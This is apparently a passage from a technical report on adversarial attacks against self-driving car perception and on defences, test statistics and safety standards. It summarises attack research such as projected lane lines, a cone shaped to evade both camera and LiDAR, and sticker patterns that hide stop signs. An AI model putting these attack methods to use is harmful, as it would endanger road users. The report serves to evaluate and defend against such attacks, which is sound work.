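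The planners ran on an Audi Q8 with live sensor data, but their output never controlled the car. The attack also assumes that someone can set all 97 numbers independently, including those that mark whether a road user exists, and no sticker or laser offers that much control. The 8 metres therefore measures the planners' sensitivity, and a physical attack would probably achieve less. Still, all three planners were almost equally accurate in normal conditions, so an ordinary accuracy test would not have revealed the problem.

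### What simulators and small cars can establish

Small robot cars let researchers test a physical attack on a moving vehicle without endangering anyone. In *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms*, a camera-guided robot drove normally for five seconds and then for eight seconds with false lane lines projected onto its track. The team ran ten trials of each attack and measured how far the steering value deviated from its average during normal driving.

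With the projection, the average deviation was 0.274 on the robot's steering scale, compared with 0.018 in normal driving and 0.723 when the researchers replaced the steering command in software. The published 95% confidence interval for the projection is 0.226 to 0.322. Ten trials with the reported spread would give a wider interval, about 0.18 to 0.36, but even its lower end is far above the normal value.

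The projection hardly changed the robot's processing time or frame rate. A monitor that looks for an overloaded computer would therefore miss the projection, although it could detect some software attacks. The team suggests comparing the camera's images with data from other sensors and with earlier frames, but did not test any defence.

The experiment did not measure whether the robot left its lane or hit anything. The robot had one camera, no sensor fusion and a top test speed of 2 metres per second. Braking distance is v²/2a, where v is the speed and a is the deceleration. At 6 m/s², a robot moving at 1.5 metres per second stops in 19 centimetres, while a car at 30 mph needs 15 metres. A small robot therefore can't test whether a vehicle would detect a stop sign early enough to brake, which determines the outcome of most stop-sign attacks.

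Simulators can reproduce that problem at any speed. Wang and colleagues cite earlier work in which their simulator's results closely matched physical tests of the same set-up. A simulation fed with detection rates from real video is good evidence of how a known tracker and brake controller respond to known detection errors. It can't supply the error rates, tracker settings or fusion rules of a production car, which outsiders rarely know.

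### What fusion does when sensors disagree

Sensor fusion is the usual defence against attacks on a single sensor. *SoK*, a 2026 review of 48 studies of attacks on perception, distinguishes two designs. Late fusion detects objects separately in the camera and LiDAR data, then matches the results, for example by checking how much the bounding boxes overlap. Early fusion combines the data before detection, for example by projecting LiDAR points onto the camera image, and a neural network learns how to use both.

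Late fusion needs a rule for when sensors disagree. If the vehicle reacts to anything that either sensor detects, a hiding attack has to defeat both. An attack that succeeds against each sensor independently in 90% of frames hides the object from the vehicle in 81%. A phantom object, however, has to appear to only one sensor. If it appears to each sensor independently in 10% of frames, the vehicle registers it in 19%.

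If the vehicle reacts only when both sensors agree, the phantom attack's success rate falls to 1%, but the hiding attack's rises to 99%. The Tesla that braked for a projected pedestrian apparently reacted when only one sensor detected something.

With early fusion, nobody writes such a rule, so it is hard to predict which sensor will prevail. In *AD²*, Sahu, Hazra and colleagues (2026) tested two agents, Transfuser and Interfuser, that combine cameras with LiDAR. In the CARLA simulator, they corrupted the camera pictures but not the LiDAR data. They simulated an attack in which sound waves disturb a camera's image stabiliser and blur its pictures.

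The team scored driving by the percentage of the route completed, with deductions for each collision or traffic offence. When every camera image was blurred, Transfuser's score dropped from 100 to 0.13 and Interfuser's from 74 to 1.5. An intact LiDAR did not keep either agent driving safely, although LiDAR can't replace a camera for some tasks, such as reading traffic lights.

Interfuser's scores generally fell less than Transfuser's, which the team attributes to Interfuser's additional safety controller. The controller also made it drive so cautiously that it ran out of time on the route even without an attack. All these figures come from a single 1.1 km route, and Interfuser sometimes scored higher under a mild attack than without one. Small differences between the scores therefore mean little, though drops of more than 95% are hard to dismiss.

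### One object hidden from camera and LiDAR

The case for sensor fusion depends on an attacker being unable to deceive every sensor at once. Cao, Wang and colleagues (2021) tested this with a single object in *Invisible for both Camera and LiDAR*. A sticker changes an object's colour but hardly affects LiDAR, while a laser that deceives LiDAR may do little to a camera. The object's shape affects both sensors, because it determines where laser pulses reflect and how light and shadow appear in an image.

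The team started with a digital model of a traffic cone and moved the points on its surface by about 3 centimetres on average. After each change, the team calculated how the cone would look to both sensors and adjusted the shape to make detection less likely. The result looked like a slightly worn cone, and the 105 people surveyed found it about as innocent-looking as the original.

The researchers had full access to the detectors from the open-source driving systems Apollo and Autoware. They counted an attack as successful only if both the camera and LiDAR models missed the object. This test is strict because no rule for combining the two models' results can recover an object that both missed.

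| Test | Set-up | Normal object | Altered object |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digital, cone and bench | 100 recorded road scenes, object 7 m ahead | Always detected | Hidden from both in 100% |
| Digital, toy car | The same | Always detected | Hidden from both in 91% to 97% |
| Full-size printed cube | LiDAR on a real vehicle, no camera test | Detected in 84 of 99 scans | Detected in 1 of 108 scans |
| Miniature printed cone | Real camera and LiDAR, 20 positions | Detected at 19 | Hidden from both at 18 |
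| Simulated drive | Apollo, 100 runs with the altered cone | No collisions | Collision in every run |

Random dents of similar size hid the cone from both sensors in only 8% of scenes, so most of the effect comes from the search for a harmful shape. The attack's success rate was above 95% at distances between 5 and 35 metres. It averaged about 75% when the team tried an object on a combination of detectors it had not been designed for.

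The physical evidence is more limited than the digital results. The team lost access to its test vehicle and never tested a full-size object with both sensors. In the miniature test, the cone stood at the equivalent of 3 to 3.5 metres from the car, but a car at 25 mph needs 7 metres to stop. None of the tests included radar in the fused detection.

Cao and colleagues therefore disprove the assumption that a camera and a LiDAR can't fail together, but a second sensor may still be useful. The attacker needed a specially shaped object and detailed knowledge of two detectors, which is more than a sticker requires. It is unknown whether a similar object could go undetected by a current driverless taxi.

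There is still little research on this question. *SoK* found that only a few of the 48 studies it reviewed attacked fusion itself. One, by Zhu and colleagues, used objects that interfere with camera, LiDAR and radar at the same time. Another, by Hallyburton and colleagues, placed false LiDAR points to match the camera picture. The review also describes a new attack that combines infrared light with LiDAR spoofing to create a phantom, but tests it only in a digital simulation.

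### Checking whether the scene makes sense over time

Several defences look for contradictions between successive measurements. If an object is at position x and moving at speed v, it should be near x + v·Δt after a time Δt. A check can raise an alarm when the new position z differs by more than a set limit:

|z − (x + v·Δt)| > limit

Suppose a car approaches at 30 metres per second and the LiDAR scans ten times a second. If the car is 8 metres away in one scan, it should have been about 11 metres away in the previous one. A phantom car that appears at 8 metres with no earlier trace would fail the check. But a real pedestrian who steps out from behind a van also has no earlier trace, so the check has to account for what was out of sight, or the vehicle could dismiss the pedestrian as a phantom and hit them.

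*Temporal Consistency Checks to Detect LiDAR Spoofing Attacks on Autonomous Vehicle Perception* (2021) applies this idea to three-dimensional objects detected by LiDAR. It leaves attacks that continue over successive scans for future work. The later laser attacks described above kept a false wall in place for much longer than a single scan. An attacker who moves a phantom plausibly would also give the check little to detect.

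PercepGuard, a check described in *ADoPT* (2023), compares an object's label with how its bounding box moves, and would flag a "person" that moves like a car. AdvIT tracks the apparent motion of individual pixels between video frames. ADoPT uses raw LiDAR points, because checks that rely on detected objects can lose information about small ones such as pedestrians and cyclists. PhyScout, a 2024 defence cited in the 2025 *SoK*, looks for sensor spoofing by checking consistency in space and time.

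### A perfect score in simulation

Sahu and colleagues built a detector, also called AD², that compares three cameras with overlapping views at two successive moments. A neural network reduces each picture to 64 numbers. One module compares these numbers across the cameras, and another compares them over time. A last step labels the current pictures as clean or as affected by one of three attacks.

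The attacks altered the picture with blur caused by sound waves, coloured strips caused by electromagnetic interference, or ghost objects added digitally. The team trained the detector on 11,210 examples from one simulated route and tested it on 4,450 from another. The table gives the share of each type that AD² and three alternatives labelled correctly.

| Method | Clean | Blur | Ghost objects | Interference |
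|---|---|---|---|---|
| AD² | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| CyberDet, an image classifier | 97.5% | 100% | 99.3% | 95.7% |
| LAP4, a measure of sharpness | 89.8% | 100% | 0% | 12% |
| CoP, an anomaly detector | 0.7% | 100% | 0% | 100% |

CyberDet's 97.5% is too low for a check that runs so often. At twenty checks a second, mislabelling 2.5% of clean pictures would cause 1,800 false alarms an hour. AD² had no false alarms in 1,780 clean examples, but its true rate could still be as high as about 0.17%, or some 120 false alarms an hour at that frequency. An operator would need a far longer test before letting such an alarm stop a vehicle.

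AD² was trained and tested on the same three attacks, generated in the same simulator, so it is unclear how it would respond to a fourth kind. CoP, which learns what is normal instead of particular attacks, recognised the blur but labelled nearly all other pictures as interference.

The team did not test an attacker who knew about the detector. They argue that such an attack would require very precise sound or electromagnetic signals, a plausible claim for those two methods. But detectors have a poor record against informed attackers. Carlini and Wagner, in a 2017 paper that Sahu and colleagues cite, bypassed ten published methods for detecting adversarial images.

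Consistency checks have a more basic limit when the altered object is real. A sticker on a sign looks the same to overlapping cameras and moves through the picture as a sign should. Cao and colleagues' cone also stays in place between LiDAR scans, and it reflects genuine pulses that pass any fingerprint check. These checks work much better against attacks that inject a signal into one channel, such as laser spoofing or false satellite positions, than against attacks that change the scene.

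### Training on attacks

Adversarial training aims to make the detector itself more robust. The developer searches for harmful changes to the training pictures and trains the model to give the right answer anyway. In mathematical terms, the developer chooses the model's parameters θ to

minimise over θ:  average over i of [ max over δ in S of J( f_θ(xᵢ + δ), yᵢ ) ]

Here xᵢ is a training picture, yᵢ its correct label and J the loss, which is high when the model is wrong. The inner part represents an attacker's search for the worst change δ within an allowed set S, and the outer part adjusts the model to reduce the damage. The search must be repeated as the model changes, which makes this much slower than ordinary training.

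The allowed set is the main limitation. A model trained to resist small stickers may still fail when someone projects light over a whole sign. The inner search is also approximate, so a low training loss only means that this search found nothing worse.

The benefit of retraining varied widely in the experiments described earlier, and neither the camouflage team nor the projection team designed new attacks against its retrained models.

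### What a certificate guarantees

A certified patch defence proves that, for a given picture, no patch up to a stated size can change the model's answer, whatever is printed on the patch and wherever it is placed. This proof replaces the search for attacks, and it holds even if the attacker knows the model and the defence completely.

Voting is one way to obtain such a proof. Take a picture 60 pixels wide, cropped to a traffic sign, and cut it into overlapping vertical strips 4 pixels wide, one starting at each pixel column and wrapping round at the edge. A classifier looks at each of the 60 strips separately and votes for a type of sign. A patch m pixels wide can touch at most

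Δ = m + 4 − 1

strips. In the worst case, each of those votes moves from the leading sign to the runner-up, which reduces the lead by 2Δ. If the original lead is greater than 2Δ, no patch of that width can change the winner.

Suppose 45 strips are classified as a stop sign and 15 as a speed limit, a lead of 30 votes. A patch 9 pixels wide touches at most 12 strips and can reduce the lead by at most 24, so the stop sign still wins by at least 33 votes to 27. A patch 16 pixels wide touches up to 19 strips and could reverse the result, so the certificate fails, although this doesn't prove that a successful patch of that width exists.

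The calculation also works in reverse, so it is useful on the road, where a sign may carry an undetected patch. If the lead in the picture the vehicle receives is greater than 2Δ, the same sign without a patch of that width would have received the same label.

The guarantee is that a small patch won't change the classifier's label, even if that label is wrong. If the classifier mistakes a clean stop sign for a speed limit sign by a large margin, the guarantee still applies to the mistaken label. Researchers therefore report certified accuracy, the share of test pictures that the model labels correctly and for which the proof holds. A certified accuracy of 60% would mean that for the other 40%, the label is wrong or the proof fails. That figure may not hold on a different set of roads.

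Certification also usually reduces accuracy somewhat on signs without a patch, because a narrow strip contains much less information than the whole sign. A wider strip helps the classifier, but each patch then touches more strips. The developer has to choose the largest patch worth defending against, but an attacker can use a larger one.

The proof in this example also assumes that the software has already found and cropped the sign. A hiding attack targets that earlier step, so a detector needs a certificate that also covers the search for the sign. A certificate for one patch doesn't automatically cover two patches, a change of shape or a projection across the whole surface. If a poster covers the entire sign, the attacker controls every strip, and no method of counting votes can recover the sign underneath.

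## What statistical test evidence says about an attacker

A road test covers only the situations that came up, whereas a certified patch defence covers every patch up to a stated size, including untested ones. The manufacturer runs the vehicle through a sample of situations from its operational design domain (ODD), counts the failures and infers how often the vehicle will fail in service. This inference is reliable only if the sample represents the situations the vehicle will meet, and an attacker can change those situations.

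### No failures in 3,000 signs

Suppose a vehicle passes m signs in a test. Each is an independent pick from a distribution D, the mix of signs, roads, weather and light that the vehicle will meet in service. If the vehicle misreads a share p of such signs in the long run, it completes the test without an error with probability (1 − p)^m, which is at most e^(−pm). Langford (2005), in *Tutorial on Practical Prediction Theory for Classification*, derives from this that, after a test without errors,

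p ≤ ln(1/δ) / m

with confidence 1 − δ. For 95% confidence, δ is 0.05 and ln(1/δ) is about 3. A vehicle that passes 3,000 signs without an error therefore has an error rate of at most about 0.1%. If the true rate were higher, fewer than one test in twenty would come out clean. One error in 3,000 raises the bound to 0.16%, and five raise it to 0.35%.

The formula requires no knowledge of how the system works, so it applies to a neural network of any size. The alternatives are less practical. According to *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026), the European Union Aviation Safety Agency asks developers for quantified bounds on how well a learned component generalises, but acknowledges that bounds from learning theory are typically too loose for large networks. The paper's own method checks every possible input, which is feasible only for components with few inputs. A 60-by-60-pixel greyscale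 image has about 10^8670 possible versions.

Langford's bound holds only if the developer stops changing the system before the test. A team that retrains on its failures and then repeats the test with the same signs can't use the bound. The signs must also be drawn independently from D, which Langford calls the "only unverifiable assumption". If the 3,000 encounters are 100 passes of the same 30 signs, and the vehicle either reads a given sign every time or misses it every time, the effective sample size is 30 and the bound is 10%.

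Even a valid bound of 0.1% is a modest guarantee. A fleet of 500 taxis that each pass 200 stop signs a day has 100,000 encounters daily, so at an error rate of 0.1% it would miss 100 stop signs a day. *Bounding the Black Box* (2026), which proposes statistical certificates for regulators, uses a failure rate of one in a billion at 99% confidence as an example. By Langford's formula, a manufacturer would need 4.6 billion encounters without a failure to demonstrate that rate.

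### The average and the worst case

The test estimates ordinary risk, the average error over D. For a classifier f, with x the picture of a sign and y its correct label, this is

R(f) = average over D of [ 1 if f(x) ≠ y, otherwise 0 ]

An attacker doesn't have to leave x as it is. Hanneke and Shaeiri (2026), in *Adversarially Robust PAC Learning with Optimal VC Rates*, define a set U(x) of permitted changes to each input and count an error if any of them makes the classifier fail:

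R_adv(f) = average over D of [ 1 if f(z) ≠ y for at least one z in U(x), otherwise 0 ]

U(x) might contain every picture of the same stop sign with a sticker up to 20 centimetres wide. Adversarial risk is still an average over signs, but for each sign it depends only on the most harmful sticker, however unlikely that sticker is to appear by chance.

Suppose one sign in 10,000 carries a sticker of this size, and one sticker pattern in a million defeats the detector. Harmful stickers then add 10⁻¹⁰ to the ordinary risk, and a test of 3,000 signs has about a one-in-three-million chance of including one. But if every sign has at least one sticker in U(x) that defeats the detector, the adversarial risk is 100%. A second detector that no sticker can defeat would have almost the same ordinary risk, so the road test couldn't distinguish the two. In the RP2 drive test, the classifier likewise made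 no errors on the plain stop sign but misread the stickered one in most frames.

Adversarial risk is a poor forecast of accidents because it is calculated as if an attacker with perfect knowledge of the detector had prepared every sign on the road. An estimate of accidents in service also has to include how often attacks happen.

### One encounter in 700

If someone has manipulated a share q of all encounters, and the vehicle fails in 70% of those, the total risk is

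(1 − q)·r + 0.7q

where r is the failure rate without manipulation. As r is small, manipulation adds about 0.7q. This reaches 0.1%, the bound from the clean test, when q is about 1 in 700.

If about four in every 3,000 signs were manipulated and the vehicle failed on average at three of them, it would have a 5% chance of driving past 3,000 signs in a public-road test without failing because of manipulation. This assumes that manipulation is as common during the test as it is in service. A test on a closed track contains no manipulated signs unless the manufacturer puts them there.

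Because q counts encounters rather than signs, a single altered sign could be enough to reach one encounter in 700. For the fleet of 500 taxis, that rate is 143 encounters a day, which could all occur at one junction. If a road crew removes the sticker after one day, the average for the whole year is only one manipulated encounter in about 255,000, which adds less than 0.0003% to the risk. But on that day, taxis would have missed the stop sign at that junction about 100 times. The yearly average spreads those failures over the whole city, although other drivers at the junction would have faced all of them.

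The 70% is also only an illustration. It is close to the share of frames in which YOLO v2 missed a poster-covered stop sign outdoors, but in the test of four production cars, only 6.67% of the attack combinations worked. At that rate, the added risk would reach 0.1% only if someone had manipulated one encounter in 67. The 6.67% applies to an attacker who picks a combination at random. But the two successful combinations hid the stop sign in every run. An attacker who rents the same model and tries the patterns in an empty car park can find this out beforehand and then succeed close to 100% of the time against that car.

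### Can an attack have a probability?

In the mixture estimate, q and the success rate are fixed numbers, as they would be for hail. Security analysts have argued for years over whether this is legitimate for deliberate attacks. The argument began with terrorism, where US agencies used the formula

risk = threat × vulnerability × consequence

Threat is the probability of an attack, and vulnerability is the probability that it succeeds. The mixture estimate multiplies the first two factors.

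Cox (2008), in *Some Limitations of "Risk = Threat × Vulnerability × Consequence"*, objected that the formula ignores correlations between its factors. Suppose a projection attack always works in dim light and never in daylight. A taxi that spends 10% of its driving time in dim light then has an average vulnerability of 10%, and if attacks came at random times, 10% of them would succeed. But an attacker who knows about the light will project only when it is dim, so every attempt will succeed and the added risk will be ten times as high. The attacker can also choose a junction with heavy traffic, so consequences can be correlated with attacks too.

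Ezell, Bennett and colleagues (2010), in *Probabilistic Risk Analysis and Terrorism Risk*, defended the use of probabilities. They argued that every probability depends on what the analyst currently knows, whether it is for a terrorist attack, a natural hazard or a technical failure. Using probabilities is also practical, because an operator with a limited budget has to compare spending on detecting altered signs with spending on better brakes, and can do so by calculating expected losses for both.

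Brown and Cox (2011), in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts*, replied that attackers, unlike earthquakes, can respond to a risk assessment. If a defender ranks five attacks by likelihood, an attacker may avoid the top two because the defender is prepared for them, and the bottom two because they are unlikely to succeed. The middle one then becomes the most likely, which makes the ranking wrong. A ranking can also be self-fulfilling if the attacker copies whichever attack the defender considers most likely to work.

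An attacker can also succeed more often by waiting for a better day. Suppose the chance that an attack would succeed varies evenly between 0% and 100% from day to day. An attacker who strikes on a random day succeeds half the time, while one who waits until the chance is at least 90% succeeds 95% of the time, after waiting ten days on average. Tests of the vehicle alone therefore can't measure the success rate, because it depends partly on the attacker.

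Keeping the assessment secret does not solve the problem, because the attacker can do research of their own. In an example from Brown and Cox, attack A has a 30% chance of success and attack B 60%. Either would kill a million people if it succeeded against no defence. The defender can reduce the deaths to 100,000 for one of the attacks, or to 200,000 for both. The usual analysis predicts that the attacker will choose B and recommends defending only against B. But the attacker may be able to find out in advance whether an attack would work. Their figures lead to the following expected deaths:

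| What the attacker can find out beforehand | Defend against B only | Defend against both |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60,000 | 120,000 |
| Whether B would work | 180,000 | 144,000 |
| Whether A and B would work | 342,000 | 144,000 |

Defending only against B is the better choice only if the attacker learns nothing. For a defender who doesn't know what the attacker can learn, Brown and Cox recommend listing the plausible attack probabilities and choosing the defence with the smallest worst-case loss, which here means defending against both. Cox had earlier favoured models in which the defender works out the attacker's best response to each possible defence before choosing one.

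In a letter, Ezell objected that intelligence analysts do account for terrorists' knowledge, and that toy examples don't show that the proposed methods would work at full scale. Brown and Cox (2011), in *Making Terrorism Risk Analysis Less Harmful and More Useful*, replied that analysts can't account for what only the attacker knows, and that one counterexample is enough to refute a general claim.

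They also criticised a US conflict-forecasting project's targets of 80% accuracy and 70% precision. An evaluation of the project had found that simple models could come close to these targets by relying largely on each country's recent past. A model based only on the past misses every new outbreak of conflict. Similarly, a fleet operator can use a log of altered signs to predict that a junction with three incidents last year will have more, but not where the first targeted attack in a new city will happen.

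Brown and Cox make the stronger case about q as a constant, but their alternative still requires someone to judge which attack probabilities belong on the list. If the list includes an attacker at every sign, that worst case will dominate every decision, and the operator may conclude that no taxi should run. A range for q with a stated reason for each end is still more honest than a single figure, and it shows how much the conclusion depends on the guess. Security engineers often avoid the question by rating how difficult an attack is instead of how often it will happen.

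### Bounds for the worst permitted change

Theorists have tried to avoid relying on attack probabilities by proving results that hold for any attacker within stated limits. The simplest such result follows from Langford's formula. If a manufacturer could establish, for each of 3,000 freshly sampled signs, that no change in U(x) defeats the detector, the formula would limit the adversarial risk to 0.1%. Failing to find a harmful sticker doesn't prove that none exists, so the manufacturer would need a proof for each sign. A certified patch defence can provide such proofs for patches up to a certain size.

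A generalization bound instead starts from performance on the training data and limits the gap between the average worst-case error on that data and on new data from the same distribution. The limit depends on how flexible the model is and how many examples it was trained on. *Rademacher Complexity for Adversarially Robust Generalization* (2018) applied Rademacher complexity, a standard measure of flexibility, to worst-case error. *Adversarial Rademacher Complexity of Deep Neural Networks* (2022) claims the first such bound for deep networks. According to that paper, earlier attempts used an easier substitute for the worst-case error, so they did not limit the actual gap.

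Hanneke and Shaeiri prove a more surprising result for classifiers with two labels. If some model in the chosen class resists every permitted change, the number of examples needed to reach an adversarial risk of ε grows as

(d + ln(1/δ)) / ε

where d, the VC dimension, is the largest number of inputs that models of this class can label in every possible way. Ordinary learning needs the same number, apart from a constant factor. Robustness therefore need not require much more data in principle, whatever the set of permitted changes.

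The result is of little use for today's perception networks. With a VC dimension of ten million and ε = 0.1%, the formula gives a sample size of ten billion examples before the constant factor. The proof also uses a learner that trains a separate model on each possible subset of the examples and combines their predictions by vote. For 100 examples, that is about 10³⁰ models, although a random selection of subsets could approximate the vote. Each model must have the smallest possible worst-case error on its subset, which adversarial training achieves only approximately.

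The learner also has to know U, the set of changes an attacker can make, before training starts, and choosing it is the hardest part for physical attacks. Researchers usually let every pixel change by a small amount, but a sticker changes a few pixels completely. In *Defending Against Physically Realizable Attacks on Image Classification*, Wu, Tong and Vorobeychik (2019) tested how much this matters, using 40 pictures of stop signs and simulated stickers. Classifiers trained against small changes to every pixel were less than 50% accurate against the stronger sticker attacks. Randomized smoothing, which classifies many noisy copies of a picture and takes the most common answer, did better, at slightly above 60%. The classifiers were much more robust against the pixel changes they had been trained on, so the main problem was the wrong choice of U.

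Wu and colleagues then trained classifiers against a rectangle with any content, placed anywhere in the picture, and these classifiers resisted the stickers far better. They left out posters that cover the whole sign because such a poster would look highly suspicious. But the RP2 team used such a poster, and a driverless taxi has no driver who might find it suspicious.

Physics sets some limits that a developer could write into U. A projector can only add light to a sign, and a laser aimed at a LiDAR can change the distance of a point but not its direction. A reasonable U may therefore exist for a single known method. But nobody can list all the methods. For example, a guarantee against stickers and projections, written before anyone had thought of using flickering LEDs, would not have covered that method.

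### A limit on how far the data can shift

Distributionally robust optimisation places the limit on the data as a whole instead of on each input. The developer takes the recorded data P̂, considers every distribution Q within a distance ρ of it, and chooses the model parameters θ that

minimise over θ:  max over Q with W(Q, P̂) ≤ ρ of [ average loss of the model under Q ]

W is often the Wasserstein distance, the average distance data points have to move to turn one distribution into the other. If an attacker alters a share q of the inputs, each by a distance s, the distribution moves by at most q·s. A radius ρ of 0.01 therefore covers an attacker who shifts every input by 0.01, or one who shifts 0.1% of them by 10.

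This is a natural way to describe a rare but severe attack, but setting the radius ρ requires judging how many encounters an attacker will alter and how strongly, so ρ still depends on the uncertain q. *A Unified Perspective on Conformal Prediction and Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Long, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) states that its method needs a known limit on any difference between the data in use and the data collected beforehand.

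*Learning the Center and Radius of Wasserstein Ambiguity Sets* (2026) describes a standard way to calculate a radius from the amount of data. This radius covers only chance differences between a sample and the distribution it came from. For N examples with k dimensions, where k is greater than two, it shrinks roughly as N^(−1/k), so with ten dimensions, halving it takes about 1,000 times as much data. A manufacturer who collects more road data can justify a smaller radius for sampling error, but the data place no limit on what an attacker will do.

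A distance measure is easier to choose for some sensors than for others. An error in a satellite position is measured in metres, and a developer can work out how many metres take a car out of its lane. Pictures have no comparable unit. Evening light can change a sign's pixel values more than a forgery that a person would spot at once.

### Sets of labels instead of one

Conformal prediction lets a model return several labels when it is uncertain. The developer first runs the finished model on n new examples and scores each by how badly the correct label fits the model's output. The developer then sorts the scores in ascending order and, for an allowed error rate α, sets the threshold t to the score at position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up. With 999 examples and α = 1%, that is the 990th score. In service, the model returns every label whose score is at most t. In this example, the returned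 set contains the correct label with probability at least 99%, averaged over all inputs. A car whose model returns both "stop" and "speed limit" could slow down until the ambiguity is resolved.

The proof requires the new input and the earlier examples to be exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information. A deliberate change to the input breaks this condition, and *ConfGuard* (2026), a study of systems that predict when machines need maintenance, concludes that the guarantee then no longer applies. An attacked stop sign could produce a set that contains only "speed limit", and nothing would indicate that the 99% figure is no longer valid.

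Robust versions add a safety margin. Massena, Andéol and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Robust Conformal Prediction via Lipschitz-Bounded Networks*, use networks whose output can change only by a limited amount when the input changes. If a change of size ε can shift a score by at most Lε, the model returns every label y for which

s(y) − Lε ≤ t

Suppose t is 0.6 and the scores for an attacked sign are 0.5 for "speed limit", 0.75 for "stop" and 0.9 for "give way". Without a margin, the set contains only "speed limit". A margin of 0.2 brings "stop" back in. A margin of 0.4 brings in all three, which protects against stronger attacks but gives the car very little information.

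The developer therefore has to choose ε with care, but two studies offer ways to make a wrong choice less serious. Qian and Xing (2025), in *Ensuring Calibration Robustness in Split Conformal Prediction Under Adversarial Attacks*, attack the examples used to set the threshold. They find that if this attack has a suitable strength, the share of prediction sets that contain the correct label stays close to its target over a range of attacks in service. Massena and colleagues also calculate how far this share could fall for an ordinary conformal predictor, at every value of ε at once. In doing so, they corrected an error that an earlier guarantee contained and a later paper repeated. A developer can use their calculation to find how strong an attack the system tolerates without first choosing ε, but must still judge whether real attackers will stay below that strength.

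That judgement is no easier than choosing U for a sticker, because ε is again the size of a change to the whole picture. The vehicle also cannot check while driving whether a change is within the limit. *Bounding the Black Box* suggests that a monitor could start a minimum-risk manoeuvre when conditions leave the range that a certificate covers, for example in extreme weather. A vehicle can measure rain, but it would need a picture of the unaltered sign to measure how far the current picture departs from it. A fleet that stores earlier images of each sign might have such a picture, though not for a temporary roadworks sign.

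A different approach is to build the score only from data that the attacker cannot change. *Robust Conformal Intrusion Detection via Traffic-Aware Calibration and Attack-Orbit Invariance* (2026) does this to detect intruders in computer networks, and aims for an exact guarantee instead of one with a margin. A vehicle's inertial sensors provide similar data, because a laser or a false satellite signal can't alter their measurements. A guarantee about position could therefore rely partly on these measurements, at least until their drift becomes too large. The vehicle has no comparable data for traffic signs, because it perceives their colour and lettering only through the camera.

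### Interference and vandalism that can be counted

Much of what goes wrong with signs and signals isn't an attempt to deceive a car. People spray graffiti on signs, put club stickers on them and turn them round for fun, and most satellite interference, as described earlier, affects vehicles that nobody targeted. These people act on purpose, but they don't choose the damage or interference for its effect on a detector, so a manufacturer can sample it as it samples snow.

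For such damage, the ordinary bound works if the sample is large enough. Suppose 1% of signs carry graffiti or stickers. A test of 3,000 signs then includes about 30 damaged ones, and if the vehicle reads all 30 correctly, its error rate on damaged signs could still be as high as 10%. That adds at most 0.1 percentage points to the overall error rate. To show an error rate below 0.1% on damaged signs, the manufacturer needs about 3,000 of them, which a large fleet could find by driving past 300,000 signs or by looking for damaged ones deliberately.

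The frequency estimates also need regular updates, because a war can make a log of satellite interference useless within days. Weather statistics can also become outdated as the climate changes, though more slowly. An operator can measure each city separately, give recent months more weight, and suspend service when the rate leaves the range the operator has tested.

An operator could also apply the bound to targeted attacks. If a fleet passes three million independently sampled signs and finds no deliberate manipulation, the frequency of manipulation, q, was at most about one in a million over that period. At a 70% failure rate, the added risk was also below one in a million. This is a fair argument against expecting an attack at every junction, but it depends on the operator recognising manipulation, which is difficult when a projection leaves no trace, and on future attackers behaving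 like past ones. If someone publishes a sticker pattern that works on a popular car and others copy it, such attacks will eventually become frequent enough to measure, but only after cars have begun to miss the signs.

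## How safety and security standards divide the problem

Suppose a driverless taxi runs a stop sign because someone has stuck a printed patch on the sign. The camera, computer and brakes all work, nobody has broken into the software, and the weather is within the operational design domain (ODD). Manufacturers use one group of standards for accidental hazards and another for attacks on the vehicle. Neither group clearly covers a patch on a sign, so the safety and security teams may each assume that the other is dealing with it.

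### A missed sign without a fault

ISO 26262, the main standard for functional safety in cars, covers hazards caused by faults in electronics and software. The taxi has no such fault, because its detector works as its developers trained it, though it misses the sign.

ISO 21448, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), covers hazards of this kind. It defines safety of the intended functionality (SOTIF) as the absence of unreasonable risk from "functional insufficiencies". An insufficiency can lie in the specification, for instance if nobody required the detector to cope with stickers, or in performance, if the developers did require this but the detector fails anyway. The standard applies to every level of automation from simple driver assistance upwards, so it includes the taxi.

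The standard also covers "reasonably foreseeable misuse", such as a driver relying on motorway assistance in a town. It does not apply to "cybersecurity threats" or to "deliberate actions that clearly violate the system's intended use", which ISO calls feature abuse. An example of feature abuse is hanging a weight on the steering wheel so that the car registers hands on it.

Neither misuse nor feature abuse describes the case well, because the person with the patch isn't using the taxi. The standard's withdrawn predecessor, ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2019), defined feature abuse as "intentional alteration to the system operation", which doesn't fit well either, because the patch alters a sign. Its published scope did not list cybersecurity threats among the exclusions. The 2022 edition does, so whether the standard covers the case now depends on whether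 a patch is a cybersecurity threat.

If the term means only attacks through computers and networks, ISO 21448 still covers the patched sign as one more unusual sign that the detector should be able to read. If it means any deliberate attempt to make the vehicle's electronics fail, the standard excludes the patched sign. Oddly, this broad reading would exclude a sticker designed to defeat the detector but not an identical club sticker that defeats it by accident, although the taxi makes the same mistake in both cases and the manufacturer may never learn who put the sticker there.

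A safety team can avoid the dispute by testing the detector on signs with stickers and graffiti, which are plainly foreseeable. That would improve the detector, but it would not find the very rare pattern that an attacker searches for. ISO 21448 does not clearly require the team to search for it.

### Exposure and attack feasibility

Safety and security engineers also rate risks on different scales. Under ISO 26262, an analyst rates how badly a hazard could injure someone (severity, S0 to S3), how often the vehicle is in a situation where a fault would be dangerous (exposure, E1 to E4) and how well people could prevent the harm (controllability, C0 to C3). The analyst then uses a table to convert the three ratings into an Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL) from A to D, where D has the strictest requirements. Combinations with the least risk are rated QM, for quality management, and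 need no special safety measures.

A driverless taxi that misses a stop sign could kill someone, and nobody on board can brake, so S3 and C3 seem right. Taxis approach stop signs on almost every trip, which suggests E4. The table in *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (Abbaspour, Mahadevan and colleagues, 2026) gives ASIL D for this combination. If the analyst narrows the situation to "approaching a stop sign with a hostile patch", exposure drops to E1 and the rating to ASIL A. In a car whose driver can normally step in (C2), the rating drops to QM. Narrowing the description alone lowers the rating, even though the collision would be just as bad.

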